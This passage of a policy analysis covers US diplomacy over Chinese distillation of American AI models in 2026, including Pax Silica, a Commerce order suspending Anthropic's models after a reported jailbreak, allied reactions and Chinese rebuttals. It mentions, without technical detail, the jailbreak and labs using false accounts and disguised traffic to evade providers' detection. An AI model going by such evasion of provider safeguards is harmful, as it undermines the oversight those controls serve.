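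British ministers had explained their position before the cable, and their answers don't suggest that the government was looking for reasons to keep Chinese models out. In February 2025, Baroness Chapman, a minister of state, told Parliament that using DeepSeek "is a personal choice" and warned that anything users entered would go to China and come under Chinese law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In December, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about the spread of open-source Chinese AI. He said the government was monitoring developments, and that open-sourcing a model "decentralises control" and lets more developers innovate, according to Parallel Parliament.

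Three months after the cable, Britain's AISI and the US CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy, describes it as the British institute's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model. This is the closest any ally is known to have come to acting on the cable's concerns. However, the institutes did not investigate how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3, and they would have had reason to test such a capable model even without the cable.

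The same former official argues that joint testing would persuade other governments better than warnings alone. A ban without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments", and Beijing would find it harder to dismiss results from several countries as American protectionism. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network. The article proposes that close partners hold regular joint assessments and include governments outside the network, such as India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan.

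CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. The governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 had to judge it without that evidence. If American diplomats had been able to share the test results then, the April 2026 cable would have been better supported.

Some governments have their own complaints about Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek's R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. An Estonian official could raise that with the American embassy regardless of how DeepSeek got its training data.

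### Pax Silica and the 35-country statement

The State Department was also offering governments an alternative to China's technology. On 12 December 2025 it had launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other supplies that AI depends on. The first members besides the United States were Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

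Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. In a talk published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he said that the United States had to develop the best AI, secure its supply chains and "ensure American-led systems are the global default". The last aim connects the initiative to the cable, because a ministry that turns down a cheap Chinese model will need another supplier, and Washington wants that supplier to be American.

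The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which members sign, does not mention distillation or China. It was written four months before the cable, so it is not very surprising that it leaves out distillation. The signatories list "frontier foundation models" among the technologies they want to cooperate on. They also recognise a need to cooperate in enforcing their policies to "protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control".

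An American diplomat could try to stretch that last phrase to cover distillation, with Claude as the sensitive technology and the thousands of false accounts as the undue access. Helberg gave this reading some support in January, when he promised that American companies would be able to work among partners "where their IP is going to be protected". But he also said that the members still had to agree on what counted as a sensitive technology. Under the declaration each government enforces its "respective policies", so a government without a policy on distillation has nothing to enforce.

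The second text is more informative because it came after the cable. At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which officials called the Declaration on AI Opportunity. It does not mention distillation or China either. The signatories say they want cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, more private investment in data centres and AI models, and regulation that encourages innovation. They support "trusted AI models", which they say include both open and closed ones.

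The signatories do not define "trusted", so whether the word excludes DeepSeek's open-weight models depends on who is judging. They also bound themselves to little, since most of the commitments begin with phrases such as "we plan to", "we seek to" and "we intend to".

The State Department hosted the summit only two months after telling every embassy to raise distillation, yet the main multilateral AI text it produced that summer left out the cable's complaint. Perhaps the department asked for a sentence on the subject and some of the 35 refused, or perhaps it didn't ask because it wanted many signatures and no argument about China.

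Pax Silica's membership still grew quickly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten new members in the week of the summit. Members by then included Germany, India, the Philippines and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the total after the summit at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

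Bean supports the initiative but has found few tangible results so far. Critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it left out Canada and Mexico. One of the more concrete projects, Pax Pass, is meant to speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama. That might eventually help enforce export controls on chips, which matters to Chinese developers, but it does not address who opens a Claude account.

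### The June access order

On 12 June 2026, seven weeks after the date of the cable, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable American models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to comply. Its other models stayed available.

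Anthropic understood the reason to be that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. No one has disclosed a connection to distillation. The government gave no details in its letter. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had alerted senior American officials after Amazon's researchers found the technique.

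Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost every new model. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but its account helps explain why foreign governments were uneasy. A foreign customer could not have predicted or prevented the order.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).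 OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

The shutdown also complicates the American accusation, made by Michael Kratsios in July, that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 was offline for more than half of the nearly five weeks between the order and K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers before 12 June or after 1 July, but it had less time than the release dates suggest.

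### Reactions in Seoul, London, Brussels and Abu Dhabi

Governments that had said nothing publicly about the cable reacted to the access order within days. One important difference is that the order was public and the cable was not. The order also took something away from those governments, while the cable mainly described what American companies had lost.

South Korea had only just gained access to Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic had added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) lists Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the government's internet security agency among the Korean members. They had received their credentials but had not started using the model in earnest, so the immediate practical loss was small.

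The science ministry said it was "calmly" establishing the facts and that officials were discussing a response in a group led by the National Security Office. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) reports that the government had announced a plan in late May for defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which made it awkward to lose a tool for finding software flaws two weeks later. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wrote that South Korea should keep cooperating with other countries but also needed its own capabilities, because "this kind of thing can keep happening at any time".

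Downing Street pressed the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web (2026) reports. Four days after the order, a speaker in Parliament, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Britain should rely on neither American models, which Washington might restrict again, nor Chinese open-source ones. The speaker wanted the government to fund a British model instead, and said the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, could train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That price would be very low for a model near the frontier, so the proposal is probably for a less capable one.

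The European Union also lost out. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had either just obtained access to Mythos or was still negotiating for it (The Next Web reports both). In a measured first response, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns as well as offering benefits (Euronews, 2026). But he also said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", and called the order a further illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder.

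Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, responded to the American reasoning by writing that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for the French AI developer Mistral.

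Some Europeans already wanted to depend less on American technology, and the order gave them a very good example to cite. Earlier in June, according to The Star, the Commission had proposed giving European suppliers an advantage when public bodies buy cloud and AI services for their most sensitive work. The German Marshall Fund says the order reinforced an existing perception that the United States was unreliable.

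The Emirati response was the most favourable to Washington. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, attended the Pax Silica summit while the Anthropic order was still in force, along with Emirati technology companies such as G42. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) presented the visit as strengthening the relationship. Sharaf told Axios that the country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", and that it was "too early to tell" how decisions like the order would affect the spread of American technology. He also said that the United States needed other countries to use its technology to keep its global position.

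The State Department saw no conflict between the order and its offer. A representative told The National that protecting critical technologies and ensuring American dominance were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was based on that understanding. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, however, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This wording doesn't guarantee access, but the order made no distinction between a Chinese laboratory and the South Korean internet security agency.

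### Singapore's three answers

Singapore is the best-documented case of a government explaining how it chooses between American and Chinese models. It gave three public answers between March 2025 and July 2026, two before the cable and one after.

In March 2025 Gerald Giam, a member of parliament, asked whether the government was considering restrictions on public officers' use of DeepSeek, as some other countries had. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2025), replied that existing policies allowed the government to judge whether a technology suited a particular use, based on factors such as "performance, security and resilience". The reply did not name DeepSeek or announce a ban.

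Those criteria would let Singapore take some of the cable's warnings seriously while ignoring its main complaint. Doing worse on unfamiliar tasks than on public benchmarks is a performance problem, and following instructions hidden in an email is a security problem. But a developer's use of false accounts to train the model does not obviously come under any of the three criteria. It might come under resilience if a Chinese developer could no longer improve its models without answers from American ones, though a ministry could keep running the version it had already downloaded.

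Josephine Teo, the minister, was warmer about DeepSeek four months later. "From the perspective of bringing down costs, innovations such as DeepSeek are very welcome," Teo told a conference in Singapore, according to Fortune. Companies have to consider price, and smaller countries want the benefits of AI without paying what the leading American companies charge. Teo added that Singapore was not using DeepSeek in its own AI development plans. It was supporting SEA-LION, a family of open-source models for Southeast Asian languages, because models trained mostly on English and Western text do poorly in the region. Teo said of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing that Singapore acts "in a way that meets our own interests".

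By the time of the third answer, Singapore had helped found Pax Silica, the State Department had sent its cable, and the access order had been issued and was no longer in force. Another member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier models, how it would secure that access against further American restrictions, and how much of a lag behind the frontier it could tolerate.

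The ministry replied on 7 July. In MDDI (2026), it says that frontier models help with specific work such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small part of demand. It says that "capable models are already available" for most industry, government and research purposes. It expects export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access to the best models, and plans to "diversify" by working with several providers. The order had ended a week earlier, so the plan applied to future interruptions.

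The ministry did not say how large a lag it could accept, but its reasoning suggests it is fairly relaxed about one. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. If most of Singapore's work does not need a frontier model, that lag matters little, and the State Department's warning that distilled models fall short of the originals is much less persuasive. The lag would still matter for cybersecurity, where a few months can decide whether an attacker or a defender finds a flaw first.

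It is unclear from the answer whether the "multiple providers" include Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, or only companies such as Google, OpenAI and Mistral. Teo's earlier welcome suggests that Singapore had no objection in principle to Chinese models, and the new answer neither withdraws that welcome nor mentions distillation. The government may have discussed distillation privately with American diplomats, but its public criteria look much the same after the cable as before. The main new concern was that Washington might cut off access to an American model.

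### Whether the access order helped Chinese models

Some former American officials think the order pushed other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. Saif Khan, who used to advise the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer these models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The reasoning is that a customer who uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers can lose access in an afternoon, but nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a copy of V4 on the customer's own machine.

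Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compared the situation to the spread of Huawei's telecommunications equipment. China can offer models and the infrastructure to run them free or at much lower cost. She worried that poorer countries could come to depend on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones, and called this a "Huawei model on steroids". That dependence would do more lasting damage to American influence than losing a few subscriptions, because infrastructure is harder to replace than models.

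*America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article by the strategist Jake Sotiriadis, describes what happened when Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 days after the order. The company's shares rose by as much as 48%, and Chinese state media contrasted American restrictions with Chinese openness. The order may have helped Zhipu, but share prices reflect investors' hopes, and a strong new model might have raised the price on its own. Neither Khan nor Sotiriadis names a government that replaced an American model with a Chinese one because of the order.

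The governments and politicians who complained were mostly not asking for Chinese models. Ha wanted South Korean capabilities, French leaders wanted to support Mistral, and the speaker in the British Parliament explicitly rejected Chinese models. Yet pursuing "sovereign AI", a country's control over its own AI systems, could still lead governments to use Chinese models. Training a strong model from scratch is expensive, so a government with a limited budget may prefer to adapt one whose weights are already public, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

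Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, uses that figure to argue that Britain should not copy any American ban on Chinese models, because a ban would most hurt British companies that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' prices. It also argues that threats to punish Chinese companies for intellectual-property theft do nothing to limit what AI models can do. The figure covers start-ups and is weak evidence about ministries, but a government that restricted Chinese models would have to deal with the start-ups' objections.

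Sotiriadis answers that downloading a Chinese model replaces one dependence with another. The user no longer has to worry about an American order, but now depends on a Chinese developer's training choices and is exposed to any weaknesses that testing has not found. This is a fair warning to a government that assumes downloading a model gives it full control.

The evidence that partners instead stayed with Washington is easier to count. Ten countries joined Pax Silica and 35 signed the statement on AI opportunity while the access order was still in force. The European Union signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* on 25 June, 13 days after losing access to Fable 5. This suggests that the order did not badly damage trust in American technology, since partners could have stayed away from the summit.

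But governments usually decide to sign such texts well in advance, and Helberg had said in January that talks with European partners were under way. Pax Silica is also mostly about chips, minerals and investment. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) welcomed more secure supplies of silicon and said that the agreement would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", though Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" that same week.

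The two views are compatible, because a government can join an American chip coalition and still let its agencies or companies use Chinese models. Singapore had in effect done this since December 2025. Neither text obliges a member to buy American AI or give up DeepSeek. The signatures are therefore good evidence that partners still wanted American chips and investment, but weak evidence about which models they would use.

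Sotiriadis proposes giving allied governments and operators of critical infrastructure lasting access to advanced American models, with clear rules for when Washington may restrict it. That would address the complaints from Seoul and Brussels better than another warning about China. Lutnick's letter lifting the order instead made continued access depend on Anthropic's conduct and on unspecified "circumstances", neither of which a foreign government can control.

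## How China responded, from April to November 2026

The Chinese government rejected the accusation as soon as the White House made it. Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for the embassy in Washington, opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and said China valued intellectual property, according to an Associated Press story carried by WYSU (2026). Reuters quoted the embassy as opposing "the baseless allegations", according to Aaj TV's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology*.

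### "Groundless" and "slander"

On 24 April, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the White House accusation. In a three-sentence reply, Guo called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026).

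In one sentence, Guo called the American claims 毫无根据 ("without any basis") and 污蔑抹黑 (roughly "slander and smear"), according to the ministry's bilingual transcript, which enfamily (2026) reposted in *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年4月24日)*. The ministry's translators softened the second phrase to "deliberate attacks". AFP translated it as a "slanderous smear" in The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026), and the state news agency Xinhua used "smear and defamation" in China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

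Guo was answering the memo, not the cable. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, had AFP's story online by 11:30 that morning, which was 4:30 a.m. in Washington. The embassy responded to the cable later that Friday, but its statement to Reuters, as Dawn printed it, repeats Guo's English wording almost exactly. Neither Guo nor the embassy addressed the cable's new element, a warning to other governments about using distilled models, or said whether DeepSeek's models lacked safeguards.

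### The demarche and the May summit

Nobody has reported whether American diplomats delivered the separate demarche in Beijing, whom they met or what response they got. Guo's remarks almost certainly came too early to be a reply to the demarche.

The most direct answer to the cable came from Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry. In *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), published on 18 May, its staff reporters wrote that Washington wanted to stigmatise Chinese AI abroad and create a rationale for more sanctions. The second aim is a reasonable reading of the cable, given its stated purpose of laying groundwork for "follow-up".

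The reporters' technical evidence is weaker. They cite Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for the journal *Nature*, for the view that DeepSeek's reasoning methods did not rely on distilling OpenAI's systems. A reviewer can judge whether a published method would work, but cannot see everything the company trained on. The reporters also date the *Nature* paper to September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, but it came out in September 2025.

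They add that Anthropic's Claude sometimes answered "DeepSeek" when asked in Chinese who had made it. This is a fair reply to Americans who treat V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT as proof of distillation.

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May, and there is no sign that they discussed distillation. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the treatment of AI as light. Trump's comments afterwards suggested little beyond cooperation on AI safety standards, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls had not come up. Trump said in July that he and Xi had "talked about it" in Beijing, but he was referring to AI in general, according to Asia Times (2026).

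Trump said he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who responded by bringing up American ones. Trump then told reporters that "what they do, we do too". Chinese officials soon made the same argument about distillation.

Fudan University notes that on the day of the meeting, Anthropic published a report warning that large-scale distillation and gaps in export controls could together help Chinese laboratories cut the American lead to a few months.

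### The accusation against Kimi K3

In July the United States accused Moonshot AI of copying a specific model. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes awe among developers and alarm in Washington. K3 was also cheaper, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

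On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese companies that distilled American models, "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, who had written the April memo, wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). According to Deutsche Welle, he also accused Moonshot of building an elaborate internal system for distilling American models and switching between ways of reaching them to avoid detection. Kratsios also said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had probably used them in Thailand.

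Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". According to Axios, Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft.

Kratsios did not publish the information behind the charge. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and AI researchers disagreed over whether the release dates even allowed it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. His caution is notable because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and had been accusing DeepSeek for over a year.

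The best-known reply from Moonshot's side came from employee Randy Xian, who wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post, along with experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

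Xian's timeline leaves out the few days before 12 June when Fable 5 was also available. Even so, the dates rule out one version of the American charge, because a developer cannot train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in two weeks. Most of K3 must have existed before Moonshot could have seen much of Fable.

The dates do not rule out a late round of fine-tuning. The Shanghai group that distilled OpenAI's o1 used about 10,000 examples, and a company could collect that many in 15 days at fewer than 700 a day. Moonshot would also have had to train on them and test the result within the same 15 days, which would be difficult but possible.

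Xian's joke also does not apply to older models. Anthropic said in February that it had traced 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. All of them took place long before Fable 5 existed, so Moonshot had plenty of time to use them. Kratsios might have made a stronger case if he had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude in general, rather than Fable 5, whose release date weakened the charge.

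### The Ministry of Commerce's reply

The Chinese government responded to the Moonshot charge on 27 July. An English translation of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) is available from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Helen Toner runs. The ministry put forward more arguments than Guo had in April:

- The "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases counts against the charge, as does the fact that some Chinese models are already world leaders.
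- The accusations have no evidence or legal backing.
- "Many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models", so the complaint is a double standard.
- Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests, then asked for more dialogue on AI.

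The claim about world-leading models has some merit. The ministry mentioned front-end coding, where K3 had just beaten Fable in Arena's tests. A model that only imitated another would be unlikely to beat it, so Moonshot must have contributed something of its own. But front-end coding is a narrow skill, and the British and American testing institutes found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking.

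The phrase "no legal backing" goes too far, because using false accounts may have broken contracts even if distillation itself is not theft. The start-ups wanted to keep using cheap models and had no way of knowing how Moonshot had trained K3, so their views are not evidence about its training. The ministry did not mention the GB300 servers.

### The talks in Chengdu

American and Chinese officials also discussed distillation privately in July, at meetings in Chengdu that became public when Reuters reported them on 17 November. According to AsiaOne's version of the report, three people familiar with the talks said US Commerce Department officials had warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. This is the earliest known case of American officials raising the complaint with Chinese counterparts in person, though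 they came from the Commerce Department rather than the State Department, which sent the cable.

The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting if it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a single American official, and neither the Commerce Department nor China's internet regulator responded to Reuters' questions.

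If the account is right, the Chinese side offered only to act on theft. The two sides disagreed about whether distillation is theft, so a Chinese regulator could keep that promise without ever acting against anyone. The offer was still more conciliatory than anything Beijing said in public, because the Chinese side accepted that some distillation by Chinese companies might be wrong.

### The September replies and the later Trump-Xi meetings

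On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, and Beijing replied the next day through two ministries and its embassy. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. She still urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". She attributed Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the charges unfounded and politically motivated, according to *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

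The Ministry of Commerce again gave the fuller answer. Its spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to let models learn from one another, and that calling it an attack showed American anxiety. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*), but did not say what these would be. In July, Semafor had reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models, which would hurt the American companies that rely on them but be hard to reconcile with China's support for open AI.

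Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry disputed neither the allegations about particular companies nor the American account of how the companies had disguised their requests. Stan calls this "a diplomatic answer to a technical document". Mao could hardly have given a technical answer if she had not read the reports, but the Ministry of Commerce did not give one either.

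Xi was due in Washington on 24 September. Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent was to lead the American side in AI talks before the visit, and that China wanted the talks to be technical, not political. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". After the summit the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), neither of which is a commitment on distillation.

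The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Reuters had named distillation as a source of friction before the meeting. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side is known to have mentioned distillation, though the leaders may have discussed it in private. There is no public evidence that Trump raised the complaint with Xi at any of their three meetings in seven months.

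### The Chinese case and the American answers

Fudan University's May analysis sets out the Chinese case at greater length than any ministry has. It begins by arguing that distillation is a neutral and universal technique. Anthropic itself called it widely used and legitimate in the post that accused the three companies. Kratsios agreed in both April and July, so the two governments do not disagree about the technique. The US objects to false accounts, disguised traffic and broken terms of use. Fudan's better point is that Kratsios left the boundary between legitimate distillation and theft vague, which lets Washington decide case by case.

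The charge of a double standard is harder to answer, though some of the usual examples are poor. Fudan cites Cursor, which did not disclose at launch that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5. Developers discovered this when they spotted the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its responses. But Cursor further trained weights that Moonshot had published, which isn't distillation. Fortune reported a better example: Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its model Inkling. This is distillation, and it at least partly supports the Ministry of Commerce's claim. The American answer is that Moonshot consented by giving its models away for others to build on, whereas Anthropic does not even sell Claude in China.

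Consent does not explain why Washington treats American companies differently from Chinese ones. Fudan mentions Alpaca and Vicuna, early models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on output from OpenAI's models. Those were academic projects, but Elon Musk's xAI is a commercial rival to OpenAI, and Musk has said that it also distilled OpenAI's models. No American official is known to have threatened xAI with sanctions, and the September advisory lists its model Grok among the targets of Chinese distillation.

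An American official could reply that xAI is not under Beijing's jurisdiction and that China might put the copied abilities to military use. That is a reasonable security argument, but Kratsios and Helberg spoke of stealing and a heist, and whether taking something without permission is theft does not depend on the taker's nationality.

The Chinese side also points out that American companies trained on other people's work without asking. Anthropic downloaded about seven million pirated books and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors. Musk asked how anyone dared to steal "the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders". The case is embarrassing for Anthropic but also offers it a defence. A California court found in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims over the pirated copies go ahead. On that reasoning, a company can be wrong to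 obtain material the way it did even if training on it is not wrong, and the false accounts are the equivalent of the pirated books. The comparison supports the American complaint about access, but not the claim that the training itself is theft.

Another argument is that Chinese progress is home-grown. Fudan lists several of DeepSeek's designs, including multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text so that long documents take less memory. Questioning Claude would not reveal how to build that. The best American reply is that good engineering and distillation can go together, because even a well-designed model needs something to learn from. Bessent ignored the engineering when he claimed in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

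Fudan's last argument is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want the government to protect their position because training a leading American model costs billions of dollars, and that investment earns less if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply. The three companies have begun sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft to work on safety. American officials describe the same economic problem as free-riding.

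The Chinese reading gets some support from an Axios report that the administration had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List over the risks of open-source models, before it threatened to do so over distillation. Chinese models are serious competition. Chen and Li report that they had drawn more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks running on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models. That overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because large customers often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

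Kratsios defended open models in the same week that he accused Moonshot. The Americans may well have mixed motives, but wanting to hold back a competitor would not make the accusation false.

### Denying distillation while calling it normal

According to CSET's introduction to the July statement, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, since one can deny doing something and also argue that it would have been legal. The ministry's wording allows for both positions. It objected to the charge that Chinese companies were "relying on" distillation and stealing, and said that the evidence was missing, but it did not explicitly say that no Chinese company had distilled an American model.

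If distillation is as common as the ministry says, it is still hard to believe that Chinese developers are the only ones who have not used the best teacher models available. Reuters found Chinese researchers openly describing such work in their papers. Fudan University predicts that American countermeasures could suddenly raise Chinese developers' costs in the late stages of training and leave them short of good synthetic data. Blocking access to American models could have these effects only if Chinese developers were using them.

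The officials in Chengdu took the more coherent position that Chinese companies distil, as others do, and that the government might act against real theft. Beijing probably avoids saying this in public because it presents Chinese AI as proof of self-reliance, and admitting that developers had learned from Claude would undermine that claim. Washington would also cite the admission to support sanctions.

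Neither defence addresses the accounts. Either Anthropic wrongly traced the traffic to the three companies, or the companies got round its restrictions. From April to November, no Chinese official is known to have said which is the case.

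## What the United States did after the cable

The State Department wrote in the cable that it was laying the groundwork for "potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government". By early December 2026, the government had taken many further steps, but most concerned Chinese or American companies, and very few involved requests to other governments.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it asked of other governments |
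|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Two House committees open an investigation of Chinese models | Nothing |
| July | Commerce Department officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu | A warning to China only |
| July | The State Department sends its posts talking points on American "kill switches" | Nothing known about Chinese models |
| 8 September | Three US security agencies accuse six Chinese companies | A general call to share information |
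| October | The US government bans DeepSeek from its own agencies | Nothing |
| 19 November | A licensing rule on chips in overseas data centres takes effect | Nothing directly, but it affects data centres on their territory |
| 20 November | The two House committees publish their report | A short set of recommendations on allies |

### The State Department's next message

No later cable about distillation or Chinese models has come to light. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent US diplomatic posts worldwide talking points on a different issue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The June access order had prompted some European lawmakers to talk of an American "kill switch", and Rubio wanted diplomats to counter that idea.

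Within three months, the department had gone from warning about Chinese models to defending American ones, which makes the warning harder to deliver. An official in Seoul who hears that DeepSeek's models are risky can reply that nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. Embassies may have kept raising distillation in ordinary meetings, which would leave no public record.

### The AI model theft bill

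Congress had a more detailed plan for follow-up before the cable went out. On 15 April, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Bloomberg, as cited in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, described the bill as Congress's first major step to address the AI companies' complaint and listed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among its possible targets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

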